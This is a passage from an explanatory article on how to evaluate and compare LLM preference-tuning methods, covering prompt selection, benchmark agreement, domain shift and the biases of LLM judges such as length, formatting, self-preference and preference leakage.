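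The same filter also helped on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model ranking from 250 filtered prompts had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes, compared with 0.455 for 250 random prompts. The filtered prompts also separated more models, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap for 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for the random prompts.

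But filtering changes what the test measures. The remaining prompts are mostly technical problems, and Arena-Hard takes two from each topic cluster regardless of how many people asked about that topic. Method A from the invented example would probably do worse on the filtered prompts than on the unfiltered ones. Li and colleagues also tested how well the benchmark separates leading models from different developers. These models differ in ability much more than two fine-tuned copies of one base model do, so a test that easily separates GPT-4 from Llama 2 may not separate DPO from IPO.

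Researchers can also pick tasks because they separate models. Mahadik and colleagues give the example of FineTasks, a project that chose multilingual tasks with low random variation and stable model rankings during training. This is reasonable if the final comparison uses different models from those used to select the tasks. If the models are the same, the chosen tasks may favour one method partly by luck, and a fresh set would show a smaller gap.

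### Reweighting and rewording

Jung and colleagues sorted the LMArena prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader ones, and found that model rankings varied by topic. They built a tool that lets people choose topics, set a weight for each and see how the ranking changes. But some of this variation may be noise. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives rankings of ten models by type of prompt, with confidence intervals, and many of the apparent differences are not statistically meaningful. Rankings for narrower topics are less certain because each topic has fewer votes.

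Changing the wording of a task can also change a ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, some models moved by up to seven places out of 15 in the overall ranking across three versions of the prompts. But the median model's score varied by only 0.034, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242. The large moves were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed separate.

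Other studies found similar effects on static benchmarks:

- In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best of several prompting methods changed the order of six models on five of seven benchmarks. The average gap between the top two had been 6 points with the basic prompt, and it shrank.
- *Position* (2025) reports a test of seven small open models on natural rephrasings of benchmark questions. Performance on a single question typically shifted by 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and task.
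- *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) ranks models by how much they gain from reasoning step by step, compared with giving a bare answer. Rewording the request for a bare answer reversed the order of 13.2% of model pairs on GSM8K and 9.3% on MATH-500.

The last of these is closest to a comparison of preference methods, because it ranks improvements over a baseline rather than raw scores. A wording that lowers the baseline makes the improvement look larger. Similarly, a prompt that works poorly for the SFT model could exaggerate the gain from preference tuning.

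None of these studies compared preference methods on one base model. Such methods often score within a few points of each other, like the models in the middle of the MÖVE table, so their order may be at least as likely to change with the prompt's wording. But models that share a base may also respond similarly to a new wording, which would preserve their order. The only way to find out is to run the comparison with more than one wording.

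### Tests that are too easy or too hard

If every method beats the opponent on nearly all prompts, a better method can score only slightly higher. Gorbatovski and colleagues had this problem when they trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with reference summaries on 500 posts.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% |
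| NCA | 91.8% |
| SimPO | 91.6% |
| IPO | 91.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% |
| DPO | 91.2% |
| ORPO | 90.2% |
| ASFT | 87.2% |

Only 2.4 points separate the top seven methods. The choice of posts alone gives each score a random error of about 1.3 points, so the methods' order is weak evidence of which is better. APO-Zero came first here and ORPO seventh, but in the chat tests on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO was in the higher-scoring group and APO-Zero in the lower one.

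The test still provides strong evidence that preference tuning helps on this task, since every preference method beat SFT alone by more than 50 points.

The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate how much a ceiling effect shrinks the measured difference between two methods. If method A would win 60% of direct comparisons with method B, the model implies that A's odds of beating any third opponent are 1.5 times B's.

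| B's win rate against the opponent | A's win rate | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 91% | 93.8% | 2.8 points |
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |

The difference in quality is the same in every row, but the gap shrinks by about three-quarters near either end of the scale. Random error shrinks too, but only by about half, so A's lead becomes harder to detect. The last row resembles Llama 3.2 3B on Arena-Hard, where the methods won about 5 to 7% of comparisons with GPT-4.

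When both methods score near the maximum, a researcher can use harder prompts or a stronger baseline. Comparing the two methods' answers directly also works and doesn't require a new prompt set.

### How far benchmarks agree

Papers often report several benchmarks, hoping that agreement between them makes a result more trustworthy. Mahadik and colleagues measured this agreement for DPO. At each Qwen3 size, they ranked the combinations of learning rate and β on every benchmark, then compared the rankings using rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the settings rank in the same order on two benchmarks, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed.

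| Model size | Mean correlation among four chat benchmarks | Mean correlation among seven static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The static tests appear to have produced more than noise, even though the correlations between them averaged near zero. If each test had ranked the settings at random, the correlations between pairs of tests would have had a standard deviation of about 0.24 to 0.33. The actual standard deviations were 0.37 to 0.64, because some pairs agreed strongly and others ranked the settings in nearly opposite orders. The static tests cover science questions, maths, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions, so a setting that helps with one can easily hurt another.

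The best learning rate also differed between the two groups of benchmarks. At 4B, the best average on chat benchmarks came from a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the best average on static ones from 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times as high. At 8B, the two best learning rates differed by a factor of ten. If someone had presented these settings as two competing methods, they could have made either look better by choosing which group of benchmarks to report. Comparisons of real methods also depend on which benchmarks researchers use for tuning. A method tuned on chat benchmarks may look poor at maths because of its learning rate, even if its loss is suitable.

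One chat benchmark can disagree with the others even when average agreement in the group is high. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating ranked nine DPO settings very similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three, at −0.17 to −0.42. On the smaller Llama models and on Qwen3, every pair of chat benchmarks agreed at least somewhat.

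Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval 2 may differ because its judge gives a one-token verdict without written reasoning, but they didn't test this. The exception matters because many papers on preference methods rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2.

Mahadik and colleagues tested how much the winner depends on which benchmarks are averaged. They repeatedly drew at random from their four chat benchmarks, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average for the nine settings they had tested at every Qwen3 size. The original best setting won again in 52 to 94% of draws, depending on model size. All of these results compare settings of a single method, with one training seed each, so agreement in comparisons of different methods could be higher or lower.

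### Why agreement doesn't make a test valid

Several benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw. In the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, one judge model scored all four chat benchmarks. If that judge gives long answers higher scores, settings that produce them will rise on all four, and the correlations will be high whether or not the answers are better. The researchers write that higher agreement doesn't establish that chat benchmarks measure true quality.

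In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared eight leading models' scores on Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard with their scores on LiveBench and HELM, which rely mainly on questions with known answers.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
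| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Evaluations agreed most with others of the same type. The correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40, for example, runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. But the pattern fits the results for DPO settings, where choosing by chat quality led to a different learning rate than choosing by static scores.

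LiveBench and HELM agreed with each other far more than the static tests did in the DPO experiments. One likely reason is that both are broad collections, and the eight models differed in general ability, which affects nearly every test. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have similar general ability, so they differ mostly in their trade-offs between skills. A benchmark's success at ranking models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that it can rank training methods.

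Two benchmarks can rank methods differently and both be valid. If a method makes a model's answers clearer but its maths worse, a good test of clarity and a good test of maths should give different results. To check whether a benchmark is valid, researchers need outside evidence about the quality they claim to measure, such as correct solutions for maths or judgements from the intended users for helpfulness.

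Papers often lack that evidence. Feuer and colleagues looked at 19 papers on post-training methods and found that 70% of those from 2024 relied only on LLM judges, up from 37.5% in 2023. The samples are small, at eight to ten papers a year, but they suggest that many claims about preference methods rest on one kind of test.

### Tests unlike the training data

A method's lead can also disappear on tasks that its training data didn't cover. Li trained all the study's Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, then tested the 1.5B ones on the 5,000 harder problems in MATH.

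| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

The gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 on MATH, or 27 of 5,000 problems. The gap among the trained models was 0.47 points on average across three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, and no method changed the starting model's score by more than 0.3 points. For the 7B models, the gap was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general benchmarks.

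Li notes that the ranking changed on MATH, with SimPO rising from last place to second. But SimPO beat DPO by only 11 problems, so it makes more sense to call the five methods tied. Much of the 19.3-point gap on GSM8K also comes from SimPO, which ran with an unusually small β. Without SimPO, the gap would be 8.9 points.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution. That is a fair description of these runs, in which the models learned to do GSM8K problems in the expected format and little of this carried over. But because every model was trained only on GSM8K, the study can't show how the methods would compare on MATH after training on harder maths, or on chat after training on conversations. Li's runs were also short, and a model that has changed little will score about the same on most tests, whichever loss it was trained with.

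With other training data, methods can differ widely on tasks that were not the main target. In the SimPO paper, for example, they differed widely on GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback. A general benchmark can therefore reveal damage in one study but not in another.

### Preference tuning under domain shift

In Li's study, training had barely affected results on the new tasks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested a case in which training did carry over. They took pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, trained them to summarise Reddit posts, and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a reference summary from the dataset. The results below are for Llama, with both SFT and preference tuning on Reddit data.

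| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

On Reddit posts, DPO beat PPO by 45.6 points. On news articles, PPO came first and DPO third, only 1.6 points behind. Someone who tested only on Reddit posts would confidently recommend DPO, but would have seen almost no reason to choose between the top three methods if they had tested only on news.

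Karouzos and colleagues interpret DPO's large drop from Reddit posts to news as a sign that offline methods specialise too much in their training domain. The scores are also consistent with DPO generalising to news about as well as GRPO and PPO. Compared with SFT alone, all three methods improved the news score by 22 to 24 points. DPO's drop is large because it also improved the Reddit score by 30 points, while GRPO added only 3 and PPO lost 15. The size of the drop also depends on the reference summaries, which may be harder to beat for news. Even before training, Llama won 45.0% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news. For someone who needs news summaries, the news score is a better guide than the drop.

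The result didn't hold for OLMo. With the same training stages, DPO's scores on Reddit and news differed by at most 1 point, while GRPO scored 8.3 points lower on news than on Reddit. Whether GRPO generalizes better to new domains therefore also depends on the base model.

In a study by Karouzos and colleagues, the training data mattered more than the training method. They had a larger model write summaries of news articles, then used these as the chosen answers and the original reference summaries as the rejected ones. Training Llama on these pairs with DPO raised its news score from 58.1% to 78.5%, while SFT alone on the same synthetic summaries reached 83.4%. When the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the benefit came from training on data from the right domain.

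These high scores hid a loss of variety. Models trained on the synthetic news summaries used the same template, opening with "The article discusses", in about 10% of their summaries, even when the articles were unrelated. The rate was 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data. The judge sees one article at a time, so a win rate can't detect this repetition, and researchers who care about variety need a separate test for it.

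Two other tasks gave different results. Moving from engineering questions to cooking questions had little effect on most scores. But when the judge also had to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the score of the Llama model trained with DPO on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. In a safety test, OLMo trained on cybercrime prompts without SFT gave safe answers to 76.5% of prompts about violence with KTO, compared with 58.1% with DPO. The study gives a clear example of a large lead that disappeared, but it covers only English and one direction of transfer per task, so it can't show how often rankings change between domains.

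### Choosing prompts and reporting the results

Before training anything, researchers should decide what kind of use their claim covers, then choose prompts, and the proportion of each kind, to match that use. A customer service model could be tested on a random sample of past customer questions. A claim about chat in general requires prompts from several sources, because LMArena's visitors and Arena-Hard's technical prompts each represent only part of how people use chat models. At least one test should use prompts that differ from the training prompts in topic or style.

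Researchers can run a short trial to check whether a test suits the base model. The trial should use the starting model and an established baseline such as DPO, because including the new method could lead researchers to keep the prompts on which it does well. If the baseline wins 90% of comparisons, they need a stronger opponent or harder prompts. During the trial, they can also remove greetings and near-duplicates and settle on two or three wordings of each static task. They should use separate prompts for tuning and for the final evaluation.

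Researchers should report every benchmark they run. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the measured gap between them on each benchmark varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher runs ten benchmarks and reports only the three most favourable to the new method, that method will appear to lead by about 2.1 points on average.

Papers should report the score, the number of prompts and the margin of error for each category. A few broad categories are usually better than many narrow ones, because a 500-prompt test split evenly into 50 topics has only ten prompts per topic. Papers should also report the weights used to calculate the overall score, so that readers can apply their own. In the invented example, the most useful result would be that A wins if more than a third of the prompts are about writing.

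## Choosing an LLM judge and measuring its biases

An LLM judge makes some mistakes at random, and these shrink the measured gap between two methods. Biased mistakes do more harm because they can favour one method. Preference-tuning methods differ in how much they change the length, formatting and tone of a model's answers, so a judge that rates long answers too highly most favours whichever method lengthens them most.

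In an invented example, people like the answers of methods A and B equally often. The judge makes the same choice as people on 80% of prompts and simply picks the longer answer on the other 20%. A's answer is longer on 70% of prompts, regardless of which answer people prefer. A's expected win rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$$

On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/805}$, or 1.76 points, so A's score is 2.3 standard errors above 50%. Many papers would report this as a significant win. More prompts would make the problem worse, because with 5,000 the same false lead would be 5.7 standard errors above 50%. The bias can also hide a real difference. If people preferred A on only 45% of prompts, this judge would score the two methods as tied.

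The false lead disappears if each method gives the longer answer half the time. Its size therefore depends on both the judge's bias and how much the two methods differ in the feature the judge favours.

### Position

The order in which a judge reads two answers can affect its choice. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. This difference was at most 0.04 for every judge, so none had a strong general preference for either position.

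Order still matters when two answers are different but close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare every pair in both orders. When six models of very different strength wrote the answers, the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict with the order on 7% of pairs. When one model wrote all six answers, the rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for GPT-5 Chat. The second test is more like comparing two fine-tuned versions of one base model.

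The two studies are compatible. A judge can call identical answers a tie, and reversals on close pairs can go in both directions and cancel out. Some reversals may also be unrelated to order, because a judge can change its verdict when it sees the same pair again in the same order.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Arena-Hard does. AlpacaEval puts the answers in random order instead, which prevents a systematic advantage but leaves more noise. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement for all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The drop occurred because a tie counted as an error when one answer was clearly better. In a win rate,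 a tie counts as half a win for each method, so too many ties narrow the gap without favouring either method.

A fixed set of criteria also helps. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced its contradictions by 16%. They think judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

Grading each answer separately avoids the effect of answer order, but it can give different results from pairwise comparison. Feng and colleagues found that a judge's grades matched its own pairwise verdicts on at most 78% of pairs when the answers came from different models, and on at most 42% when they came from the same model. A ranking based on MT-Bench grades may therefore differ from one based on pairwise comparisons, even with the same judge.

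### Length

To measure length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which the second version of an answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. A separate test compared markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, with plain prose that had the same content. The scores below run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer or the markdown.

| Judge | Length bias | Markdown bias |
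|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

If there are no ties, a length score of 0.40 means the judge picked the longer answer 70% of the time. With only 50 pairs, the two slightly negative scores could be due to chance. But the judges clearly differ, so a method that adds filler would do better with Llama as the judge than with Claude. When Soumik compared complete answers with cut-off versions, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. Preferring the longer answer is therefore sometimes correct, which makes the preference hard to remove.

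The length of a model's answers can greatly change its score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their length-controlled win rate corrects for this. It starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference on each prompt $x$:

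$$P(\text{model beats opponent on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{d_x}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, $d_x$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function keeps the length term between −1 and 1, so extra text matters less as the difference grows. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder for the opponent than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ describes the prompt and $\psi$ measures how much it matters for this model.

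The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate $\gamma_x$ for every prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep these values fixed, and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the judge's preferences for the new model.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

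In the invented example, A wins 60% of comparisons when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. If we ignore the prompt term and assume the differences in length are large enough that tanh is close to 1 or −1, the log-odds of A winning are 0.405 in the first case and −0.405 in the second, which gives $\theta = 0$ and $\phi = 0.405$. Setting the length term to zero then gives a predicted win rate of $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, which removes A's false lead.

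### What length control leaves in

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which the model's answer is longer with prompts on which it is shorter. If a method makes every answer much longer than the opponent's, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the quality of the method. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, so in that case the regression tends to attribute the result to the method.

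They added the penalty to stop developers from raising their length-controlled win rate by cutting most answers down to a few characters and leaving only the best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length of the cut answers. When the researchers truncated GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty reduces the benefit of truncation but doesn't eliminate it.

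Length control reduced the effect of asking for concise or detailed answers, but much more for one model than another. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference in scores between the two requests fell from 41.4 points to 9.7. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it fell only from 13.8 to 12.2. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real quality, because a very concise answer can leave out useful information. Still, 12 points is about twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the SimPO paper.

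The best evidence for length control is that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But these correlations are based on 38 models of widely differing ability, so they are weak evidence about whether the correction works when comparing methods that perform similarly.

Users receive answers at their actual length, so when a longer answer is better because it is more complete, a length-controlled win rate can leave out some of that benefit. Researchers can report the raw and length-controlled win rates together, with each method's average answer length. If A leads only on the raw rate, readers will know that its lead depends on longer answers.

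### Formatting and tone

Four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly favored markdown, choosing the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is small, but the difference is large for most of the judges. If one method teaches a model to use more headings and bullet points, these judges could rank it first even if its content is no better.

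Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the bias remained strong. Researchers can also add formatting to the regression that corrects for length. Arena-Hard 2.0 corrects for both length and markdown, according to Lushtaku and colleagues. Researchers can also convert all answers to plain text and judge them again. If A's lead disappears, it probably came from formatting, although plain text can make a useful table or code harder to read.

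Feuer and colleagues studied how style contributes to the measured benefit of DPO. They had GPT-4o mini compare answers on Arena-Hard and give separate verdicts on several criteria. The answers came from public versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the Magpie dataset, with and without DPO.

| Criterion | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40.8 | 67.8 |
| Completeness | 46.7 | 73.9 |
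| Style | 47.2 | 72.8 |
| Correctness | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| Conciseness | 28.2 | 17.0 |

The overall score rose by 27 points, and the completeness and style scores rose by almost as much, but the correctness score rose by only 10. All these scores come from one judge, which may rate an answer higher on each criterion if it rates the answer highly overall. Still, the pattern suggests that much of DPO's gain here came from longer, more polished answers.

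Feuer and colleagues then edited the DPO model's answers and had the judge score them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's overall score by 96% and shorter wording lowered it by 63%, but changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. The judge may have failed to detect the false statements, or it may have detected them but given them little weight. A newer judge might detect more of them.

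A judge's written reasons are an unreliable way to find such biases. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two judges compare answers labelled as dating from 2025 and 1950, then swapped the labels. On explanations written for a general audience, the swap produced a 30-percentage-point change in how often GPT-4o picked the first answer. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its reasons, which referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness. To find out whether a feature affects a judge, researchers need to change that feature and see whether the verdict changes.

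### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. This is difficult to measure, because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two explanations:

- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score that a judge gives its own answers with a trusted reference judgement of the same answers.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. A judge makes mistakes on hard questions whoever wrote the answers, so only the excess counts as self-preference.
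- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how a panel of other judges ranks the same answer.

In the last of these studies, which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce this self-preference, which was about 8% smaller when judges were told which model had written each answer. Removing the scoring rubric didn't reduce it either.

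Self-preference can change the size of a gap without changing the ranking. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three different judges and got the same order each time. But Mistral Large led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 11.2 points when Mistral Large was the judge. A change of 8.7 points could easily reverse the order of two preference-tuning methods.

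An LLM judge may also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this bias using judges that never score their own answers, so any favouritism must be towards those other models. The paper cites earlier work in which judges showed the same bias even when they followed a rubric.

### Preference leakage

In a comparison of training methods, the judge may have written or rated the training data, even though it usually isn't one of the models under test. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge tended to favour "student" models trained on data it had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller student models, varied with the type of question, and was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

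Many published comparisons have this problem in some form. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may score well partly because it has learnt to write answers that GPT-4 models rate highly. If two methods use the same preference pairs, both can benefit, but the one that learns GPT-4's stylistic preferences more thoroughly may benefit more. The risk is greater when the methods use different datasets and the judge rated only one of them.

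An independent re-test of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) shows how hard it can be to measure the effect afterwards. DNO is an iterative method that uses the DPO loss. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger teacher model rates them along with its own answer. The model then trains on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the teacher, which supplied the ratings, and as the judge and the opponent. In further runs, they replaced the teacher with a larger open model from the same family as the one being trained (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Mistral Large 2) but kept GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.

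| Starting model | Before training | GPT-4o as rater | Open model as rater | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 82% |

The missing 38% and 18% of the gain may not all have come from leakage. GPT-4o may also have been a better rater, in which case some of the difference is real. The gain that remained could also include leakage, because Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in the runs with open raters, and the models may still have learnt from GPT-4o's writing.

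The share of the gain that a model keeps also depends on the score used. The Llama model kept 94% of its gain on raw win rates, compared with 62% on length-controlled ones. Length control lowered the score of the model trained with open ratings by 7.3 points and that of the model trained with GPT-4o's ratings by only 2.9, although the second model wrote longer answers. This can happen because the regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the Llama model kept 45% of its length-controlled gain, while the Mistral model did slightly better with the open rater than with GPT-4o.

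Leakage could also affect the comparison between DNO and offline DPO. DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from the same Llama model, reached 37.0%. DNO led it by 8.3 points with GPT-4o as the rater but by only 3.1 with the open rater. Switching to the open rater removed more than half of DNO's lead, whether the cause was leakage or poorer ratings.

Tsai and colleagues report that the original work on preference leakage found an average leakage score of about 24% when the judge and the data generator were the same model, and about 3 to 9% when they were different models from the same family. They warn that these figures come from other settings, so subtracting them from DNO's results wouldn't give a corrected score.

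A better test changes both the rater and the judge. These scores are invented:

| Training data | GPT-4o as judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs rated by GPT-4o | 45 | 41 |
| Pairs rated by another model | 40 | 39 |

The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings leads by 5 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 2 with the independent judge. The 3-point difference is an interaction between the data and the judge, the pattern leakage would produce. The remaining 2 points are better evidence that GPT-4o's ratings improved the model. The independent judge should come from a different family than either rater, or it may also favour one rater's data. The test also needs many prompts, because the interaction combines the random errors of four scores.

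Even without leakage, the DNO results would need careful reading because Tsai and colleagues trained each model only once and the Mistral model's average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506. They didn't check whether length control works for such long answers. They also note that a high score from one judge doesn't establish quality, since even a fixed, meaningless answer can score highly on AlpacaEval 2.

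### Agreement with people

The most common way to choose a judge is to measure how often it agrees with human votes. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

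Lushtaku and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human votes on English prompts from LMArena, using the 20 models with the most votes. They also ranked the models by each judge's verdicts and calculated each ranking's correlation with the human ranking.

| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) | $0.25 |
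| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.91) | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) | $0.74 |

If there were only two verdicts and each were equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on 58.5% of prompts. Part of the disagreement comes from the votes. When the researchers relabelled 200 prompts in French and English, their labels had a kappa of only about 0.2 with the original votes. Skywork-Critic had the lowest kappa even though its developers had trained it specifically to judge answers.

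The rank correlations are too uncertain to separate most of these judges. There are only 20 models, and many are close in strength, so small rating errors can swap two models' places. Older studies often reported higher correlations because their models differed more in strength.

Lushtaku and colleagues also used Gemma 4 to estimate each model's Elo rating, and the estimates differed from the human ratings by 54 points on average. Errors that large could hide a typical gap between methods, such as SimPO's leads over DPO, unless the judge makes similar errors for both methods.

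Kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge is fair to two methods. Suppose that on every prompt, a random person has a 55% chance of preferring A, and the judge also picks A at random 55% of the time. They agree only as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 0, but the judge's win rate is correct on average. The biased judge in the first example matches people on 90% of prompts, including half of those it decides by length alone. Its kappa is 0.8, yet it wrongly puts one method 4 points above an even score. Researchers should therefore check separately whether a judge's disagreements with people favour one method.

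A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Soumik tested a prompt that asked judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, and ran it with the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest of any judge, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost. Agreement barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But on LLMBar, the same procedure lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%, so a prompt that works well on one kind of test needs checking on another.

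A judge should also remain available. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies can change or withdraw closed models, which makes old results impossible to repeat. An open model avoids this problem if researchers record the exact version and prompt.

### Agreement between judges

A second judge can show whether a result depends on one judge's biases. Mahadik and colleagues had Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B judge the same answers from models trained with nine combinations of DPO's learning rate and β. The researchers ranked the combinations by each judge's scores and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

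| Benchmark | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Elo | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench | −0.17 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the judges agreed closely on the average benchmark score but less well on some individual benchmarks. At 14 billion, for example, the correlation between judges was 0.95 on the average and 0.45 on MT-Bench. Researchers who report a single benchmark therefore have more reason to use a second judge.

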